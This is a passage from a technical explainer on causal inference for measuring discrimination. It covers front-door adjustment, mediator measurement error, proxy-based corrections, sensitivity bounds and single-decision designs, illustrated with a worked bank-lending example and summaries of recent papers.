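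Jung applied both learners to United States road deaths. The treatment is whether a state has a primary seat-belt law, which lets the police stop a car solely because someone is not wearing a belt. Belt use is the mediator, and the outcome is whether an occupant died. The estimated effect was a lower risk of death for over 95% of the units in the data, and age, time of day and being the driver explained most of the variation in the estimates. Each individual estimate contains error, so this result does not show that the law protects 95% of people. The data come from the Fatality Analysis Reporting System, which covers only crashes in which somebody died. If a belt saves a lone driver, the crash is not recorded, so belt use affects which crashes are in the data.

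An auditor searching for subgroups faces the same problem with noisy estimates, because the group that looks worst among many will look that way partly by chance. The guarantees cover the average error over everyone and give no confidence interval for that group. It would be safer to choose the subgroup using half of the files and estimate its average effect using the other half, but this would spread the ten foreign-born applicants with long histories over two halves and several age groups. The learners also handle only yes-or-no mediators so far.

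### Neural networks and prompts under the same name

Some recent work in machine learning uses the name "front-door adjustment" for methods that remove spurious patterns from predictions. *Debiased Multimodal Personality Understanding through Dual Causal Intervention* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) predicts personality from videos with a neural network and uses a representation that the network learns as the mediator. It treats age, gender and race as confounders to adjust for, so it does not estimate their effects. Its diagram also lets hidden causes influence the mediator, which the front-door criterion forbids. *Causal Prompting for Implicit Sentiment Analysis with Large Language Models* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model's written reasoning as the mediator between a question and its answer, and selects the answer with the largest estimated effect. Such methods can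 make predictions more accurate or, by some measures, fairer, but an auditor cannot use their results as estimates of the effect of race or age.

### Errors in the mediator

All of these estimators assume that the mediator is recorded correctly. Suppose the bank's files list the wrong credit history for a random 10% of applicants, while the loan officers see the right one. The difference in recorded credit history between the groups shrinks from 40 points to 32, and the apparent effect of a long history on approval from 50 points to 37. The formula then gives −0.12 instead of −0.20, an estimate 40% too small. If the files instead list the wrong birthplace for 10% of applicants, the formula gives −0.15, partly because comparing people with the same recorded birthplace no longer removes all the confounding.

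For continuous variables, Thoemmes and Kim derive the bias in linear models. Let r be the reliability of the recorded mediator, meaning the share of its variance that comes from the true one, and let ρ be the correlation between A and the true mediator. If only the mediator contains random error, their formulas imply that front-door adjustment recovers the fraction

r(1 − ρ²) / (1 − rρ²)

of the effect.

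| Correlation of A and M | r = 0.9 | r = 0.8 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 90% | 79% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 75% | 43% |
| 0.8 | 76% | 59% | 26% |

The loss grows with the correlation because the formula compares people with the same A. The more A determines M, the less M varies among those people, so error makes up a larger share of the recorded variation.

Such errors are less harmful in ordinary mediation analysis. *Time-dependent mediators in survival analysis* (2020) notes that they only move part of the effect from indirect to direct, and leave the total effect unchanged because the analyst estimates it without the mediator. In a front-door analysis, the indirect effect is the estimate of the total effect, so the part that moves is left out of the estimate and looks like confounding.

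Thoemmes and Kim's example probably contains this kind of error, because its mediator is the hours that 935 Korean students reported studying mathematics. In an ordinary regression, each extra point of confidence in mathematics is associated with 2.00 more points on a test, while the front-door estimate is 0.507. If 70% of the variation in reported hours among equally confident students were real, the corrected estimate would be 0.507/0.7 = 0.72. For measurement error to explain the whole difference between 0.507 and 2.00, that share would have to be about 25%.

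An analyst who knows how often the errors occur can correct for them. *Testing Mechanisms* (2024) shows how to recover the true distribution when, for example, another dataset contains both survey answers and official records for the same people. The bank's faulty files would list 170 foreign-born applicants with long histories and 330 with short ones. With a known error rate of 10%, the true number of long histories is (0.9 × 170 − 0.1 × 330)/0.8 = 150. Repeating the calculation separately for approved and refused applicants restores the original estimate, provided the errors are unrelated to birthplace and approval among people with the same true history. *Estimation of natural indirect effects robust to unmeasured confounding* (2018) gives an estimator that tolerates random error even when the error rate is unknown, but it needs further assumptions, including that the recorded mediator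 varies more in one group than in the other.

Errors in data about discrimination are often not random. If the files listed a fifth of the foreign-born applicants' long histories as short, perhaps because part of the history was abroad, the formula would give −0.22 and overstate the effect. The auditor also needs to know what the loan officers saw, because if they used the same faulty entry as the auditor, that entry is the mediator and contains no error for this purpose.

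Recorded education is a particularly crude mediator, because a file may show only whether someone has a degree. Suppose 40% of minority applicants have a degree, and 20% of those graduates went to a selective university. For the other applicants, the figures are 60% and 50%. An employer hires 20% of applicants without a degree, 40% of ordinary graduates and 70% of graduates from selective universities. Nothing confounds race and hiring, and the two groups are equally large. The true total effect is −10.6 percentage points, but a front-door analysis with the degree as the mediator gives −6.1, so an analyst would wrongly attribute the other 4.5 points to confounding. Recording the university would solve this, but only 8% of minority applicants went to a selective one, so the estimate would depend heavily on a small number of people.

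## What can be done when the conditions fail, 2023 to 2026

Even when the mediator is perfectly recorded, the front-door estimate is wrong if the mediator shares unrecorded causes with the attribute or the outcome. Sensitive attributes are especially prone to this problem because a family's circumstances influence many things. Parents' money affects who can migrate, helps children build a credit history and affects how a loan officer sees them. If it is unrecorded, it violates both back-door conditions, the one on A and M and the one on M and Y.

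### When family wealth also lengthens credit history

Take again the version of the lending example in which family wealth raises the chance of a long credit history by 20 percentage points:

P(M=1|A,U) = 0.6 − 0.4A + 0.2U.

The true total effect is −0.20, but the front-door formula gives −0.15. The 1,000 files divide as follows, and the auditor cannot see the column on wealthy families.

| | Applicants | From wealthy families | Approval rate |
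|---|---|---|---|
| Born abroad, long credit history | 180 | 89% | 91.7% |
| Born abroad, short credit history | 320 | 75% | 37.5% |
| Born in the country, long credit history | 320 | 25% | 72.5% |
| Born in the country, short credit history | 180 | 11% | 18.3% |

The formula estimates the effect of birthplace on credit history at 28 points instead of 40, because the greater wealth of the foreign-born offsets the other 12. It estimates the effect of a long history on approval at 54 points instead of 50, because applicants with long histories are wealthier even among people with the same birthplace.

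The error grows as wealth influences credit history more strongly. In the table below, only the strength of this influence changes, and the average chance of a long history stays the same.

| Effect of wealth on the chance of a long history | Raw gap | Front-door formula | True total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.02 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 20 points | +0.04 | −0.15 | −0.20 |
| 40 points | +0.10 | −0.09 | −0.20 |

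### Recorded common causes

The problem is easiest to solve when the files contain the shared cause. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Inference with Conditional Front-Door Adjustment and Identifiable Variational Autoencoder*, keep the requirement of full mediation but relax the other two. There must be a set W of recorded variables such that

- W blocks every back-door path from A to M;
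- A and W together block every back-door path from M to Y.

The effect then follows from the formula that Makhlouf and colleagues derived in 2020 for a recorded covariate. If the bank recorded family wealth, the auditor would find that the foreign-born are 40 points less likely to have a long history within each type of family, and that a long history adds 50 points. Multiplying the two gives an effect of −0.20.

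With wealth recorded, simple back-door adjustment would give the same answer. Conditional front-door adjustment is useful when another shared cause is unrecorded. Self-confidence, for example, might make people more likely to emigrate and more impressive at an interview. It can stay unrecorded as long as it does not affect credit history.

A rough indicator of the shared cause only partly solves the problem. Suppose the files show whether an applicant's parents owned their home, which is true of 80% of wealthy families and 20% of the others. Using home ownership as W moves the estimate from −0.15 to −0.17, not all the way to −0.20.

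Xu and colleagues also consider an unrecorded mediator that left traces in other variables, as tar in the lungs shows up in sputum and urine tests. Their program, CFDiVAE, uses a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its inputs into a few hidden variables from which it can reconstruct them. The network learns a stand-in for the mediator from at least three independent traces, and the program uses it in the front-door formula. The traces must contain little noise, and so far the method handles only discrete data and linear relationships.

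On simulated data with a known effect, the program needed many records to be accurate. Its average error was 86% of the true effect with 500 records, 40% with 1,000, 9% with 2,000 and 2% with 20,000. Most of the established methods that ignored the hidden confounder were wrong by about 20% at every sample size. With 1,000 records, the number in the German Credit data, an analyst would have gotten a more accurate estimate from one of those methods.

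Xu and colleagues then applied the program to the Adult census data, with sex as A and income as Y. They called the hidden mediator "stereotype" and used marital status, relationship, education, weekly hours, occupation and type of employer as its traces. They estimated the effect at 0.176, which they consider consistent with a 2017 analysis in which other researchers estimated the indirect effect of sex through marital status at 0.175 and the direct effect at 0.025.

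The agreement is with the indirect effect, which a front-door formula measures when sex also acts directly. Xu and colleagues leave out the direct effect because it is small. Calling the mediator a stereotype also makes full mediation look more plausible than it is, because a stereotype is a belief held by employers, while the network summarises facts about the workers. If an employer pays a woman less than a man with the same education, hours and occupation, that effect does not pass through any of the variables the network learned from. Shah and colleagues' search had found no valid set in the same dataset, so it gave no estimate. CFDiVAE has no such test, so it produces an estimate whether or not the conditions hold.

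### Traces of an unrecorded cause

In July 2026 Guo and colleagues, a different team from the one that developed the targeted estimators, showed how to correct the front-door formula when a hidden cause affects A, M and Y. Their method needs two proxies, which are recorded variables that reflect the hidden cause. It also allows a second hidden cause to link A and Y, and needs no proxies for that one.

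In the bank example, the two proxies are parental home ownership and private schooling. We assume that each occurs in 80% of wealthy families and 20% of the others, and that neither affects credit history or approval. The method then works in two steps.

The auditor first compares applicants with the same birthplace and credit history but different schooling. Among the foreign-born with long histories, the bank approves 94.1% of those who attended a private school and 85.0% of the rest. Since schooling does not affect approval, the 9.1 points must come from family wealth. Home ownership is 18.2 points more common among the privately schooled, so each point of home ownership goes with half a point of approval. The same ratio appears in the other three groups, and the approval rates in all of them fit

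0.05 + 0.5M + 0.5 × (home ownership).

The coefficient of M is the true effect of a long history, 50 points instead of the apparent 54.

The auditor then does the same for credit history, comparing applicants with the same birthplace but different schooling. The shares with a long history fit

0.533 − 0.4A + 0.333 × (home ownership),

in which the coefficient of A is the true effect of birthplace, 40 points instead of 28. Because everything in this example is additive, the total effect is the product, −0.4 × 0.5 = −0.20. Adjusting for home ownership as if it were wealth gave −0.17, whereas two equally crude proxies together recover the exact answer.

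Guo and colleagues prove that the effect is identified under any of three sets of assumptions. In terms of the bank,

- birthplace may affect schooling but not home ownership;
- birthplace may affect home ownership but not schooling; or
- birthplace may affect schooling but not home ownership, and home ownership has no connection with approval except through wealth.

The last set is stricter than the first, but it lets an analyst recover the whole distribution of the variables, including the hidden one, and so calculate other effects too. All three sets require proxies that vary enough with the hidden cause. A yes-or-no proxy, for instance, cannot distinguish three levels of wealth. No test can confirm from the data that the proxies meet this requirement.

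In a simulation with yes-or-no variables, the true effect was 0.258. The table compares the ordinary front-door formula with the simplest estimator for each set of assumptions. The typical error combines the paper's reported bias and variance.

| Records | Front-door average | Front-door typical error | Proxy averages | Proxy typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.159 | 0.10 | 0.163 to 0.237 | 0.10 to 0.13 |
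| 3,000 | 0.161 | 0.10 | 0.242 to 0.259 | 0.02 to 0.06 |
| 6,000 | 0.161 | 0.10 | 0.249 to 0.258 | 0.02 to 0.05 |

With 1,000 records, the proxy-corrected estimates varied so much that the uncorrected front-door formula was about as accurate. More data made the corrected estimates much better but did not change the front-door formula's error. In a second simulation, with both continuous and yes-or-no variables, the true effect was 0.169 and the front-door formula gave about 0.30, so the formula can overstate an effect as well as understate it.

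A more elaborate estimator tolerates errors in some of its models. Guo and colleagues tested it on 3,000 records with a deliberately wrong model of the mediator. It averaged 0.243, while the corresponding simple estimator gave −0.181, which has the wrong sign. But the elaborate estimator divides by differences that can be close to zero, and with 1,000 records it averaged about 260 billion. Keeping one of those divisors away from zero brought the average down to 0.333.

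Some datasets record parents' occupation, education or housing, which can serve as proxies for childhood circumstances. It is harder to satisfy the restrictions on what each proxy may affect or reflect. A private school may lead to better jobs, and so to a longer credit history, whatever the family's wealth. If A is race, discrimination against the parents may have determined where they could buy a home, so home ownership may depend on race as well as wealth. An auditor could then use the second set of assumptions, but only if race has no such influence on schooling.

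### Grouping variables until the diagram fits

A diagram with many variables may fail the front-door criterion but meet it after the analyst groups some of the variables. Mao and Little (2025), in *Front-Door Reducibility*, call a diagram reducible if the analyst can form groups of causes (including A), mediators, and outcomes (including Y) that together meet front-door conditions. The usual formula then applies to the groups. They prove that the outcome group never needs to include anything but Y.

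The grouped formula can make the calculation much simpler. In Mao and Little's opening example, the general identification algorithm returns an integral over seven variables, while the grouped formula needs only two causes, one mediator and the outcome. But some identifiable effects have no such short form. Mao and Little show three diagrams that are not reducible even though the general algorithm can identify the effect.

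Unlike grouping mediators, grouping causes changes the effect being measured. Suppose the bank's files record whether each applicant has a permanent job. Birthplace affects both the job and credit history, the job also affects credit history, and credit history affects approval. An unrecorded trait, such as a confident manner, helps people get a permanent job and impresses the loan officer. Credit history alone is not a valid mediator, because the job affects it and shares an unrecorded cause with approval. Adding the job to the mediators does not remove that shared cause. Adding the job to the causes solves the problem, because the auditor then holds the job fixed, which blocks the path from credit history to approval through the confident manner.

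The result is the effect of setting birthplace and job together. Suppose being born abroad lowers the chance of a permanent job by 30 points, and a permanent job raises the chance of a long credit history by 40 points. Being born abroad also directly lowers the chance of a long credit history by 28 points. The full effect on credit history is then −0.28 − 0.3 × 0.4 = −0.40, and the total effect on approval is −0.40 × 0.5 = −0.20, as before. The grouped analysis compares foreign-born and native-born applicants who have the same job, and gives −0.28 × 0.5 = −0.14. This is the correct effect when job is held fixed, but it leaves out the 6 points that arise because being born abroad makes it harder to get a permanent job. An auditor who reported −0.14 as the total effect of birthplace would understate the disadvantage.

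Only one of the twelve reducible diagrams that Mao and Little present requires a larger group of causes. Their algorithm tries sets of causes together with sets of mediators until it finds a combination that works, so its running time can grow exponentially with the number of variables. An auditor who wants the effect of A alone can start with the faster searches by Jeong and colleagues or Wienöbst and colleagues. Grouping causes does not help with the bank's original problem, because the analyst cannot hold unrecorded family wealth fixed.

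### What can be relaxed and what cannot

Because the formula always needs full mediation but not always the two back-door conditions, Wu and Robeva could replace Pearl's three conditions with two:

- no back-door path from A to M is open;
- once the analyst conditions on M, no open path leads from A to Y that begins with an arrow out of A and does not return to A.

The first is one of Pearl's conditions. The second includes full mediation, since a direct arrow A → Y is such a path. It replaces Pearl's condition on M and Y and excludes fewer diagrams.

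One of their diagrams has two mediating variables, of which A affects only one. For the bank, let careful people have both longer credit histories and larger savings, wherever they were born. The bank looks at credit history and savings but cannot observe carefulness itself. Credit history then has a back-door path to approval,

credit history ← carefulness → savings → approval,

and birthplace does not block it. Pearl's condition fails, but the auditor can include savings in M even though birthplace does not affect them. Conditioning on savings blocks the path, and the front-door formula with both variables gives the right answer. The conditions that Mao and Little state for their groups also permit this, because they allow the other mediators to help block a path.

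If carefulness also impresses the loan officer directly, nothing in the files can block the path

birthplace → credit history ← carefulness → approval.

Credit history is a collider here, so conditioning on it opens the path. Wu and Robeva prove that the formula then fails for some data-generating process. In their counterexample, A is a fair coin and Y is determined by a second, hidden coin. M is equally likely to be 0, 1, the result of the first coin or the result of the second. A has no effect on Y, but the front-door formula gives P(Y=1|do(A=1)) = 8/15 and P(Y=1|do(A=0)) = 7/15, an apparent effect of almost 7 percentage points.

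The other back-door condition can fail harmlessly when A consists of several variables. Suppose an auditor studies birthplace and nationality together, and birthplace affects both nationality and credit history. The open path from nationality back to birthplace and on to credit history violates the condition, but it does no harm because the auditor is setting birthplace as well as nationality. Wu and Robeva leave open the problem of finding a condition that separates all the harmless cases from the harmful ones.

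These relaxed conditions are of limited help in measuring discrimination. They usefully allow some mediators to share unrecorded causes with each other, as job, savings and credit history usually do, but they don't allow an unrecorded family circumstance to affect both credit history and approval, as it does at the bank. Because full mediation is necessary, no weaker set of conditions will let the front-door formula measure the total effect when a decision-maker may also react to the attribute itself.

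### Bounds in place of an estimate

An auditor who can defend neither full mediation nor an unconfounded mediator can still use sensitivity analysis to estimate a range for the effect. The auditor assumes a maximum strength for the hidden confounding and calculates which effects are compatible with it. *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* presents a neural framework that does this for the direct, indirect and spurious effects of a sensitive attribute.

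The strength of the hidden confounding is a number Γ (gamma) of at least 1, where 1 means there is none. For an attribute with two values, Γ is the most that knowing the hidden cause can multiply or divide the odds of belonging to a group. At the bank, the odds of being foreign-born are 1 to 1 among all applicants, 4 to 1 among those from wealthy families and 1 to 4 among the rest, so the correct value is Γ = 4.

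The calculation is short when it ignores the mediator and considers only the total effect. The auditor wants the approval rate that would obtain if everyone had been born abroad, but observes only the people who were. Some kinds of applicant may be more or less common in the whole population than among the foreign-born. If p is the share of applicants in the observed group, Γ confines the correction factor for each kind of applicant to the range

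p + (1 − p)/Γ to p + (1 − p)Γ.

With p = 0.5 and Γ = 4, the factor ranges from 0.625 to 2.5. The bank approves 57% of the foreign-born when wealth affects credit history. Giving every approved applicant the smallest factor produces the lowest possible rate, 0.57 × 0.625 = 0.36. Giving it to every refused applicant instead produces the highest, 1 − 0.43 × 0.625 = 0.73. The same calculation for the native-born, starting from 53%, gives 0.33 and 0.71. The total effect therefore lies between 0.36 − 0.71 = −0.35 and 0.73 − 0.33 = +0.40.

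| Assumed Γ | Lowest total effect | Highest total effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.04 | +0.04 |
| 1.5 | −0.13 | +0.20 |
| 2 | −0.22 | +0.28 |
| 4 | −0.35 | +0.40 |

The range for Γ = 4 contains the true effect of −0.20, but it is too wide to show whether being born abroad helps or hurts. Narrowing it with these files would require further assumptions. The front-door formula gives a precise figure only because it also assumes full mediation and the back-door conditions.

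An auditor rarely knows Γ. One option is to limit the hidden cause by comparison with a recorded one, for instance by assuming that family background matters no more than twice as much as education. Another is to find the smallest Γ at which the range includes zero. For the bank this is about 1.08, so very weak confounding could explain the whole raw gap. Explaining a larger gap may require much stronger confounding, and sensitivity analysis is then more informative. The bias formulas from the job training study serve a similar purpose for front-door estimates.

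Direct and indirect effects are harder to bound because each combines two values of A. The framework rewrites each effect using quantities that each involve only one intervention, then takes the worst case for each quantity. It allows only hidden causes that link A to one other kind of variable, so it does not cover a hidden cause shared by the mediator and the outcome. Family wealth is such a cause in the bank example, so the true direct and indirect effects could lie outside the calculated bounds.

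The framework can also train a prediction program whose worst-case effects stay below chosen limits. In one experiment on simulated data, the authors trained the same neural network in three ways and calculated bounds on each version's direct, indirect and spurious effects, averaging the results over five runs.

| Training | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| For accuracy only | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 | −0.02 to 0.01 |
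| Fairness limits, assuming no hidden confounding | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Fairness limits on the worst case | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 | 0.00 |

Ordinary fairness training removed most of the indirect effect but left about half of the direct one. The direct effect under this training had a standard deviation of 0.05, so five runs are too few to measure the advantage of the worst-case method precisely. In other simulations, the bounds contained the true effects whenever the assumed Γ was large enough.

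The experiment on real data used a United States survey of prison inmates to predict the sentences of drug offenders, with race as the sensitive attribute and the prisoner's history as the mediator. The network trained for accuracy predicted much longer sentences for non-white than for white offenders, while the one with worst-case limits predicted similar sentences for both. This shows that the training changes the predictions as intended, but not how much of the original difference came from discrimination by the courts, and the true effects are unknown, so the results cannot be checked against them.

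### A question about one decision

Much of the difficulty comes from trying to measure everything that follows from an attribute. In *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020) instead focus on a single decision, whether prosecutors charge someone after an arrest. Using about 20,000 felony arrests in a large American county, they ask whether a prosecutor would have decided the same case differently if the file had described the arrested person as being of another race.

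The cause here is the race that the prosecutor perceives, which someone could change by editing the file. The police may have arrested people partly because of race, and critics of such studies have argued that this biases any analysis limited to arrested people. Gaebler and colleagues reply that the arrest comes after the officer perceives race but before the prosecutor does. The arrest and the contents of the file are therefore background factors for the prosecutor's decision, and the analyst may adjust for them.

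Let A be race as the prosecutor perceives it, x the recorded facts of the case and Y the decision to charge. Among arrested people, the effect is

Σ_x P(x) [P(Y=1|A=1,x) − P(Y=1|A=0,x)].

This is back-door adjustment applied to one stage. It requires that, among cases with the same recorded facts, race be unrelated to how the prosecutor would decide under either description. It also requires that each kind of case include people of both races. The analyst can check the second requirement in the data and, if necessary, leave out offences for which the police arrested people of only one race. The result then applies only to the remaining cases.

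The first requirement fails if prosecutors use information that the analyst lacks and that differs between the groups. Gaebler and colleagues give the example of witness statements that are missing from the analyst's files and more often available in cases with white suspects. They also simulate a county in which officers discriminate when they arrest people and write reports, while prosecutors see only the report, the criminal record and race. An analyst with all three can accurately estimate discrimination by prosecutors without knowing everything that led to the arrests, but one who lacks the report generally cannot.

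Unlike front-door adjustment, this design allows and measures a direct effect of the attribute, and it works regardless of what made the groups' files different. But it needs a record of every important factor behind the decision that differs between the groups, while front-door adjustment can still work when one is unrecorded.

The bank's files lack such a record. Among applicants with the same credit history, the bank approves the foreign-born 19 points more often, so a one-stage analysis of the existing files would wrongly suggest that the officers favour them. If the files also recorded family wealth, the analysis would correctly find no difference, because these officers do not react to birthplace. If the officers instead lowered the chances of the foreign-born by 10 points, the same analysis with family wealth included would find exactly −0.10, the part of the effect that a front-door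 estimate misses.

The one-stage design is therefore preferable when the complaint is about how a particular person or office treated people, and the decision-maker worked from a file that the auditor can also read. Good examples are prosecutors who decide from police reports and admissions officers who never meet the applicants. The design is much weaker for interviews. It is also hard to apply when one person makes several decisions in quick succession, such as a police officer who stops someone and then uses force, because there is no clear moment between the decisions when the perceived race could change.

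An effect measured from a later starting point leaves out whatever happened earlier. If an officer would not have arrested a white person for the same behaviour, the resulting charge is partly an effect of race, but a study of prosecutors does not count it. Gaebler and colleagues point out that every total effect has a similar limit, since it also starts at some chosen moment. An effect measured from the arrest excludes the decision to patrol a neighbourhood, and one measured from birth excludes how race affected the parents. In the bank example, an auditor would find no effect of birthplace when starting at the loan interview, but an effect of −0.20 when starting at birth.
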